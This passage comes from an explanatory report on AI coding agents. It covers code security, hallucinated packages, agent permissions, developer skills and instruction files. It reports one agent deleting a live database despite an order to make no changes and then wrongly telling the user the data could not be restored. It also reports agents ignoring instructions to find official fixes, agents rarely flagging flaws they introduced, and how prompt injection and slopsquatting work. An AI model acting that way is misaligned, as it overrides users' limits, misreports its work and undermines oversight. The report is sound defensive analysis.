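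Tests catch many errors, but the number of tests is a poor guide to what they catch, as the delivery example shows. Xia and Miller expected projects that often change their tests to have less trouble with agents' code, but found no reliable link. Keeping changes small should help because a reviewer can follow the whole change, but none of these studies measures how many faults this prevents. Agents don't always make small changes. In the Python projects, Claude Code's merged PRs were larger than people's, while Copilot's were smaller.

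The evidence for human review is somewhat stronger. Xia and Miller found that each additional ten percentage points in a project's share of PRs merged without review was associated with later commits changing agents' lines about 6% faster relative to people's. The association is only just distinguishable from chance, and it includes all changes, not only bug fixes. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways, which could explain it.

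AI can do some of the reviewing, as Anthropic's automated reviewer does. In the simplest case, if a share p of changes contains a fault and the reviewer catches a share c of those faults, p × (1 − c) of the changes remain faulty. With invented figures of 10% for p and 60% for c, that is 4%. The reviewer will catch fewer faults if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, for instance by misreading the same ambiguous request. In the shop example, a reviewer that sees only the function and its two passing tests has no evidence of a fault. With the delivery rule in its context window, it could detect that the function ignores the discount.

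Xia and Miller object to automated review because review is the point at which people still limit how much code enters a project. They argue that once a team depends on the volume of code that agents can write and check by themselves, going back to human review would mean falling behind on work the team has already planned around. They didn't measure automated review and don't claim that it is worse than human review.

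## Is generated code secure?

Security depends on how a program handles input designed to cause harm. Code can therefore pass every test its developer wrote and still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

### A query that returns everyone's orders

Suppose an online shop needs a function that looks up a customer's orders by email address. An assistant might write it in Python like this:

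```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

For `ann@example.com`, the database receives a command ending in `WHERE email = 'ann@example.com'` and returns Ann's orders. But a visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` into the email box instead. The command then ends in `WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, and the visitor gets every customer's orders. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of database commands. The repair takes two small changes:

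```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

The database now receives the command, with a question mark in place of the email address, and receives the address separately. It looks for a customer whose address is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds none. Both versions give the same result for Ann, so testing with her address won't reveal the difference.

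### Why models write the weak version

Pre-training makes a model more likely to write what usually comes next in public code, and plenty of public code builds queries by joining strings. Reinforcement learning may not correct this habit, because if the reward depends on passing ordinary tests, an insecure function that joins strings can earn it as well as a secure one. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, points out that models have had abundant training signals about whether code works. A request such as "look up orders by email" also describes both versions equally well.

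Models now usually avoid SQL injection, but they do much worse on some other weaknesses. Veracode, another vendor of security tools, tested more than 100 models for its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Each of the 80 tasks gives the model a function with a missing piece and a comment that describes what the piece should do but doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the completed function. On average, the models wrote safe code in 83% of the SQL injection tasks and 87% of those that involve choosing an encryption method. For cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that a visitor has typed in, the figure was 15%. For log injection, in which a visitor forges entries in the program's records, it was 12%.

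Veracode argues that using a placeholder in a database query is always safer than joining strings, so a model can learn it as a fixed rule. To prevent cross-site scripting, the model has to determine whether a value came from a visitor, which may depend on code in another file. Veracode calls this a limitation of the models' architecture that more training data won't solve. Its test can't establish that, because each model was given only one function, whereas an agent can open the other files.

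But agents often don't look for the relevant code. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turned 144 real vulnerabilities from 51 open-source projects into 145 programming tasks, each with functional tests and a working attack. One task was to write the part of an image library that reads the dimensions of a GIF file. The library's readers for other formats reject images with a width of zero, but the request didn't mention this check. When the context lacked such a check, GPT-5.4's code passed all the functional tests, but a zero-width GIF broke it in every run. When the context included the reader for another format, the model copied its check and the attack failed every time.

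Yu and colleagues also ran three agents that could explore the whole project. The agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. About 71% of their searches were for things like file formats, and 9% named a security concept. Agents produced secure code in 34.5% of runs where they found and used the safeguard, and in 12.7% of runs where they never saw it. Some of that difference may be because the first group of runs had easier tasks. In a controlled comparison, adding exactly the right code to the context raised the share of secure solutions from 12.6% to 24.8%. Missing information therefore explains some of the failures, but most solutions were still not secure when the models had the right code.

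### Early studies of Copilot

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) was the first well-known measurement of the security of generated code. Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming situations in which a security mistake was likely, and about 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable. The rate for ordinary code would have been lower, since most code offers fewer opportunities for such mistakes.

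In 2022, Perry and colleagues asked 47 people, some of whom had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, to do security-related tasks. People with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure (also described in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026). According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a user study by Sandoval and colleagues partly conflicts with this result. In that study, students writing C with an assistant introduced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one.

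### Has security improved as fast as correctness?

By 2025, researchers were testing whole programs by attacking them. *BAXBENCH* (2025) asked models for 392 web backends, the server side of web applications. Attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) tested agents on 186 feature requests from real Python projects. A human developer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The agents saw only a description of the feature, and hidden tests checked that their code worked and did not contain the same vulnerability. Endor Labs has since repeated this test, called SusVibes, on newer models, which makes it useful for tracking progress. The first row below comes from the paper, and the others are Endor Labs' results from March and September.

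| Agent and model | Date | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Correctness improved before security. The gap between the two rates was 45 percentage points in 2025, grew to 77 in March 2026 and fell to 50 by September. Since the spring, security has improved faster than correctness, which has little room left to rise, but more than half of the working solutions from the best agent in the table still had the flaw. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the agent programs differ and Endor Labs used 200 tasks and added a check for cheating. The repairs are also public, so a newer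 model may have seen some of them in training. Endor Labs confirmed substantial recall of this kind in Fable 5.1's predecessor.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a broader test, with 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability was the basis for three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Six agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. No agent got all three tasks right for more than 12% of the vulnerabilities. Agents were less likely to finish larger tasks, but no less likely to write secure code for them. They almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated rule, such as who may see a record.

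These rates come from difficult cases. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities whose repairs touched many lines and files, and both tests use places in code where people had already made a mistake. By design, the original human code in SusVibes failed the security tests in every task, so the results can't show that agents write less secure code than people do.

Veracode's repeated tests suggest that the security of generated code has barely changed. The average pass rate was 55% in its first report and 56% in summer 2026, when the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. But the average depends heavily on which four kinds of weakness Veracode chose to test. Models would average about 85% if it tested only SQL injection and encryption, and about 14% if it tested only the other two. Scanners also make mistakes. When Yu and colleagues compared scanner results with real attacks, the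 scanners missed 40% of the code that the attacks broke and flagged 27% of the code that withstood them.

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven developers, with three successive releases from each. They ran 380,800 short programs that the models wrote for 119 tasks. Every developer's newest release wrote secure, working code more often than its first, but each still wrote some working code that was insecure. Some of the newest commercial models did worse than their predecessors on memory and arithmetic flaws, so a firm that switches to a newer model can't assume that every kind of flaw will become rarer.

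### How existing flaws spread

Agents imitate the code around them, which usually helps because new code should fit the project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the surrounding code is unsafe. The study used 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, with two copies of each project. The task was the same in both copies, but similar code elsewhere in the project had a safety check in only one.

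Across five agents, the share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average with the unsafe copy. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. The drop was only about 3 points when agents wrote a separate web application next to unsafe ones that they didn't need to read. Agents copied more unsafe code when told to follow the project's style. They copied less of it when warned not to bring in bugs from existing code, but they also copied less of the good code.

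When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases. When asked instead to explain the code, they cited a similar unsafe passage 77% of the time. But they had seldom warned about the flaw when they first handed over the work. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Once a flaw is accepted into a project, agents can copy it in later changes. Sun and colleagues studied only a single step of this process, so the long-term decline they warn of is a prediction. It still gives firms a reason to repair known weaknesses before letting agents work on a project.

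### Reminders, scans and attacks

Asking for secure code is an easy remedy, but its effect varies. In Sun and colleagues' web tasks, a general reminder to follow good security practice helped substantially. In Yu and colleagues' tasks, it added only 1.3 points and made some programs reject legitimate input. One possible explanation is that a reminder prompts the model to use security practices it has already learned but can't supply a project's own rules. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, a medical records system required a particular permission to amend a patient's record. With a general reminder, models wrote code that either checked only that the user had logged in or required administrator rights, which shut out the clinicians.

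*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that scanning and repairing the code raised the share of clean results from 54% to 70% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 47% to 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A clean result means only that the check found no problems, so the code may still be unsafe.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang et al., 2026) shows that an automatic check can be misleading. In the study, GPT-5.4 mini repaired its own code over five rounds, guided by different kinds of feedback, and hidden tests then graded the result. When the feedback came from a language model that read the code, the share that model judged secure rose by 16 points, but the hidden tests showed no improvement. When the feedback came from a program that attacked the running code and reported what happened, the share that passed the hidden tests rose from 61% to 87%.

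Those tasks were short and self-contained. On SusVibes, the same attacks raised the share of secure solutions by only 3 to 5 points, and only 25% of GPT-5.4's solutions were secure after repair. Real projects have many more places to attack, and the agent has nothing to repair when an attack fails to find a flaw.

### Packages that don't exist

Most software relies on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python. Assistants sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, because they generate likely text, and a plausible name can be likely even if nobody has published a package under it. *PackMonitor* (2026) summarises the largest study, in which Spracklen and colleagues gave about 40,000 programming questions to 16 models. Of more than a million recommended packages, 19.7% didn't exist, and there were 205,474 different made-up names. The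 rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and about 21.7% for open ones. All 16 models date from 2024 or earlier.

An invented package name would normally cause a harmless error during installation. But anyone can register an unused name on a public registry, so an attacker can ask popular models many questions, collect the names they invent most often and publish malicious packages under them. A developer who then follows a model's suggestion installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It is a variant of an older attack that uses common misspellings of popular package names.

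How often coding models invent packages depends on the request. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own machine. They invented packages in 0% to 10% of routine requests and in 40% to 73% of requests written to provoke the error. Half the suspicious names already existed on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so checking that a package exists is not enough. A list of packages the firm has approved is safer. Checking packages matters more with agents, which can install one without anyone reading its name.

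### Agents with a developer's credentials

An agent that runs commands usually does so with the permissions of the developer who started it, so it may be able to read passwords and access keys, change the live system or delete files. Its wrong commands take effect at once, whereas a wrong suggestion in a chat window has no effect until a person copies it.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a browser-based coding platform. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that agents working on an app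 couldn't access its real data. It also announced a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything.

Attackers can also misuse an agent's access by hiding instructions in text it will read, which is called prompt injection. A web page, a bug report or a package's documentation might contain a line telling the agent to send the project's access keys to some address. Everything the agent reads goes into the same context window as the developer's request, so the model may follow the planted line. The weakness resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a command. SQL injection can be reliably prevented because a database can receive the command and the data separately, but a language model has no equally firm boundary between the two.

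Technical limits on what an agent can do are more dependable than instructions to the model. Endor Labs found that agents ignored explicit instructions and searched a project's change history for the official repair. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the project's original code in half of its runs, but every attempt failed because the test machines had no network access. A firm can give an agent a separate account with few permissions, a copy of the data and a short list of sites it may reach, and require a person to approve any command that is hard to undo.

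### Finding and repairing flaws

Agents can recognise flaws in code that people wrote as well as in their own. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Without these tools, which also add vulnerabilities to new code, many such flaws would have remained for attackers to find.

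Fixes can lag far behind the discovery of flaws. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the reports may be too recent to have been fixed. But someone has to confirm each flaw, check that the fix doesn't break anything else and release it, and users stay exposed until they install the new version.

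## What do developers and firms lose by relying on assistants?

Tests, scanners and limits on an agent's access stop some faults, but the last safeguard is usually a developer who reads the change, understands it and can repair it. Heavy use of assistants may weaken that safeguard. Developers may stop checking carefully because the output is usually right, and they may lose the skill to check it or never acquire it. A firm can end up with code that no employee understands, too few junior developers to replace its senior ones, and a way of working that depends on one supplier's product.

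### Accepting what the machine produces

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that follow from it. A developer makes an error of commission by merging an assistant's wrong fix, and an error of omission by missing a bug because an automatic reviewer didn't flag it.

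The bias is worse when correcting the AI takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

Skipping a check can still be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 changes from an assistant are right and that each takes ten minutes to check properly. Finding the five faulty ones takes 1,000 minutes, or more than three hours each. That time is worth spending to catch a fault that would stop customers from paying, but may not be for one that would only misplace a button.

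In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch defects that automatic checks miss. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python used an agent to write code for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the checks fail in another two. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

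Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught the defect. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher on the task where they caught it. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though part of the difference is the time it takes to repair a defect.

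A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came right after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The tasks were also small and nothing depended on the result, and developers may check code more carefully when their own customers will use it.

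### How developers supervise agents at work

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use coding assistants, three-quarters of them software engineers. 25% said they read every line of generated code thoroughly before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. By contrast, three-quarters of the experts in METR's first trial read every line they accepted.

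In Bangladesh, too, more experienced developers were more likely to read all the code the assistant wrote. About half of those with more than seven years of programming did so, compared with 10% to 13% of the others. Careful readers were much less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68), and they reported accepting fewer bugs. Nearly everyone (99%) had accepted code that turned out to have a subtle bug, which is unsurprising over months of daily use. All these figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and Facebook groups.

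Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers wrote a plan, gave it to the agent and reviewed the result. While the agent worked, some watched its commands and edits, but others planned another task, and one said he sometimes watched YouTube. When they found a problem, they usually told the agent what to change and fixed only small things by hand. Developers on Reddit described putting more effort into the plan so that they could watch less. Park and colleagues didn't measure how many faults got through, so it's unclear how well this works.

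Agents also ask for permission to act, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In the company's tests, an automatic mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure. Anthropic benefits when customers leave its agents running for longer, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

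According to usage data in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble, which is a sensible use of limited attention if they recognise the signs.

### Learning a library with and without AI

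Developers used to learn a lot as a by-product of their work. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how a developer with a bug would search for answers, read explanations, weigh alternatives and write a fix they could justify. An agent that supplies the fix removes most of those steps.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured the effect in a randomised trial. They paid 52 programmers $150 each to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, such as loading one file while processing another. None of them had used Trio before, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the trial mostly tested experienced programmers learning something new.

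Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on concepts, reading code and finding errors, without using AI.

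The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is 15% of the total, though Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%. The gap equals 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who worked without AI would outscore a randomly chosen person who worked with it about 70% of the time. A gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 100 such trials. AI didn't clearly save time, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

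The largest gap was in the questions about finding errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Those without AI also ran into more errors that came from misunderstanding Trio itself. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by getting stuck and working out why.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it:

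| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
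| Repeatedly asked it to find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The weighted average of these scores is 51%, which implies that the group without AI scored roughly two-thirds. The seven people who asked only about concepts therefore learned about as much as the group without AI, but they also took about as long as that group's average of 23 minutes. Those who had the assistant write everything finished a few minutes faster but learned much less. People who typed out the generated code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it.

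These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so the table doesn't prove that asking such questions protects learning. The main comparison is sound because AI access was assigned at random, but it covers one library, one hour and a quiz taken straight afterwards. Participants also had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needs it at work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents demand even less of the user, but they didn't test this. The result runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen's work through a fellowship.

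### What happens to skill over months

Shen and Tamkin's trial measured how people learn a new skill, but there is little evidence on whether working developers lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Logs from coding tools cover huge numbers of people, but they record what people produce, not what they could do unaided.

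Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both questionnaires. 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code, and their work shifted somewhat towards checking it. They felt more productive but reported more mental effort and fewer stretches of uninterrupted concentration. The questionnaires also asked about skills, but the paper does not include those answers. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 28% felt that their skills were eroding. Such self-assessments could be wrong in either direction, just as developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed.

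Much of the remaining evidence comes from students and hobbyists:

- *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a ten-week experiment in which 32 undergraduates learned React, a tool for building web pages. Those who relied more on AI learned less.
- *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Skill grew more slowly among users whose records showed stronger signs that AI was replacing practice, except among those linked to elite competition teams.
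- *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who had asked did worse after the researchers took it away.

In all of these studies, weaker learners may simply have relied on AI more. Maier and colleagues pooled ten studies of students and pupils and found no clear effect on learning. A steady loss of skill among professionals is plausible, but nobody has measured it well yet.

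### Code that nobody understands

Developers normally understand the code they write because they had to think it through. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this still holds when developers use an agent. They had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses, in up to 50 minutes. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add features to it using only the chatbot.

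Students with the agent built a better game faster, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their code. They did only slightly better when adding features, although they started from a more complete game. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at adding features. This comparison is weaker evidence because randomisation doesn't ensure that these students were otherwise similar. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically scored 62% on the questions, compared with 78% for those who approved each file separately, but those who approved each file already knew more about web programming. The students recognised that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it.

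Professionals report something similar. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 93% agreed that AI had at some point solved a problem for them in a way they didn't understand. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 regular users of agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience, and 12 worried about no longer understanding the codebase.

If one developer doesn't understand a piece of code, it matters little as long as colleagues do or the code is easy to learn. In the trial by Borg and colleagues, developers extended unfamiliar code about as easily when it was written with AI as when it was not. The risk grows when a system is large and agents wrote all of it, because there may be no one to ask why an odd-looking line is there.

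Teams can write such knowledge down. Latif and colleagues asked 14 developers to build a small application and, midway, to explain or change part of it. Developers understood code that they had written or that followed their team's shared conventions, and seniority mattered less. Many teams now put these conventions into instruction files that the agent reads automatically. But Latif and colleagues cite an analysis of 238 such files in which over 99% departed from recommended practice in at least one way, and teams rarely corrected early mistakes. An outdated file can mislead an agent, just as an outdated wiki misled an Amazon engineer, by the company's account.

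### Fewer junior posts

Senior developers start as juniors, and agents are best at the simple tasks that juniors used to learn on. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which draws on payroll records from tens of thousands of firms. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers in the same firms has grown by 6% to 12%.

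The fall has been measured, but its cause is disputed. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and cutbacks hit newcomers first. Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) finds that permanent hiring of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

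*Vibe Coding* (2026) forecasts that if organisations stop hiring juniors now, they will have no senior developers in five to ten years. The decline would probably be slower. Suppose a firm has 200 seniors, loses 10% of them each year and replaces them by promoting 20 juniors it hired five years earlier. If it stops hiring juniors today, it keeps 200 seniors for five years, because it can still promote the juniors it has already hired, and then falls to about 118 by the tenth year. If it instead cuts junior hiring by 20%, it still has about 184 seniors after ten years.

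The damage builds up slowly and takes as long to repair. A firm that notices a shortage in year seven must wait until year twelve for new juniors to become senior. It could hire seniors from elsewhere, but not if its competitors have made the same cut. The forecast assumes that firms will need as many seniors as they do now. Stronger agents could reduce that number, or raise it by producing more code to supervise. *Vibe Coding* reports that computer science enrolment at four-year US colleges fell 8.1% in 2025–26, the steepest fall of any field, so firms that want juniors later may have fewer to choose from.

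### Depending on a supplier

Microsoft gave some of its divisions and engineers access to Claude Code from late 2025. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* records that, shortly after 29 April 2026, Microsoft announced internally that most of them would lose their licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Microsoft made this decision itself, as the customer, and had its own product ready as a replacement. But the case shows that engineers can lose a tool they use every day within weeks, and a firm without its own replacement would find the same change harder.

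Suppliers can also change a tool while customers are using it. When Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code for several of its plans, developers who relied on permission requests as a safeguard had to change the setting to keep them. Customers are exposed to price rises too. Only 35% of the developers surveyed by Latif and colleagues had an employer who paid the whole bill, and 21% paid it all themselves. Developers in the observed sessions chose models by price and let the cost of tokens influence which code they accepted, so a price rise could affect how carefully people work as well as what they spend.

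An outage reduces output more if people can no longer work without the tool. Suppose agents raise output by 24%, the gain in merged pull requests at Microsoft. If developers go back to their old pace during a day-long outage, the firm loses 19% of that day's usual output (1 − 1 ÷ 1.24). If half of them can't or won't write code by hand, it loses about 60%. The second case is hypothetical, but METR has already had trouble finding developers willing to do half their work without AI.

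### Does it matter if skills change?

Programmers have given up skills before. Few can write machine instructions, because compilers translate their code into them. Shen and Tamkin expect details such as the exact form of a command to matter less in future, which is partly why they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. But a compiler follows fixed rules and almost never makes a mistake, so programmers don't have to read its output. AI-generated code still needs correction often enough that someone must be able to read it and find the errors. The comparison with compilers will become more convincing if defect rates fall far enough.

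Supervising agents is a skill too, and Latif and colleagues argue that people who are good at it benefit more from assistants. The evidence so far suggests that this skill depends on knowing how to program. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but Balepur and colleagues similarly found that students who already knew web programming understood the agent's code better. If supervisors need programming skill, a firm that lets that skill decline loses some of its ability to supervise agents.

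Firms can also argue that they can replace their suppliers, and Microsoft's switch supports this. Plans and instruction files are mostly plain text that another agent can read, but developers' habits are harder to transfer. At Microsoft, engineers who had used Copilot in their editors were more likely than others to try the command-line version, but their odds of sticking with it were 12% to 15% lower. Those engineers were free to return to the older tool, so the figure is weak evidence about a forced switch.

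### What has been tested

There is plenty of advice on staying in practice, but researchers have tested only some of it. The best evidence on understanding one's own code comes from a trial by Balepur and colleagues, in which students who had to write or adapt the code understood it better. But they finished less of the game, so a firm might reserve this way of working for code its staff must know well, or for people who are still learning.

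Experiments on AI-assisted decisions cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people over-rely on the AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its answer. A reviewer could apply this by noting what a change should do, and which unusual inputs it must handle, before reading the agent's summary. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is much easier than working it out.

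Showing people what they missed may also help. After Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Everyone received this feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the rise. Participants' confidence matched their results no better than before.

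*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received code reviews written by a language model. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The model's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned, which did not help them find errors of omission.

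## How can a model learn a private codebase?

Training on public code doesn't teach a model the names and conventions in a company's internal libraries. IBM researchers Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) give an example from a private database program in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*. They asked GPT-OSS-120B to fill in a call to the program's own logging function. Given the whole file up to that point, the model got only three of the required arguments right and left out the rest. It had learned how logging usually works, but not that this function expects two zeros and a severity code in a particular order.

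Most companies have too much code to fit in a model's context window. At about ten tokens a line, a million lines come to ten million tokens, ten times the capacity of a one-million-token window. A monorepo of two billion lines would fill 20,000 such windows. Ten tokens a line may be too low, since the C++ code collected at the Chinese company Tencent for *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) averages about 16.

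Filling the window is also expensive. At $5 per million tokens, an agent that called the model 40 times with a full window to fix one bug would cost $200, before any discount for repeated text. Models also become less accurate as irrelevant text builds up in the window, an effect known as context rot. A firm that doesn't train the model on its code therefore has to pick out the passages that matter for each task.

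### Instruction files

The easiest method is to put an instruction file in the repository. Many tools read a file named AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. The file typically describes the project's layout, the commands that build and test it, and the team's conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

These files don't clearly help agents solve more tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files generated by a model lowered it by 2%. Either change could be due to chance. The generated files also raised the cost of each task by more than 20%, because the agents ran more tests and read more code. The agents followed instructions, such as which tool to use to install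 packages, but descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them find the right files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Claude Code succeeded in 25 of 45 runs with a context file and 24 without one, while Codex succeeded in 29 of 51 with the file and 30 without. The near misses came mostly from engineering mistakes. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain, since it would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time.

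The files may still save time. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex redo 124 small changes, and the median time fell from 99 seconds to 70 with the file. They didn't test whether the code was correct. Such savings may come from avoiding slow steps. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, and Claude ran the suite less often and finished 23% sooner than without the file, though on only five tasks. A short file of facts that an agent would otherwise learn slowly is probably worth writing. Firms with unusual build tools may gain more than these projects did, because models already know the standard Python tools well.

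### Letting the agent search

Most agents find code by running keyword searches with commands such as `grep`, which lists every line that contains a given text. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 agents, and eight of them work this way, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The method needs no preparation, works on the current version of the files and finds exact names, which helps with internal libraries. For example, an agent that doesn't know how to call a logging function can search for the function's name and copy the pattern from existing calls.

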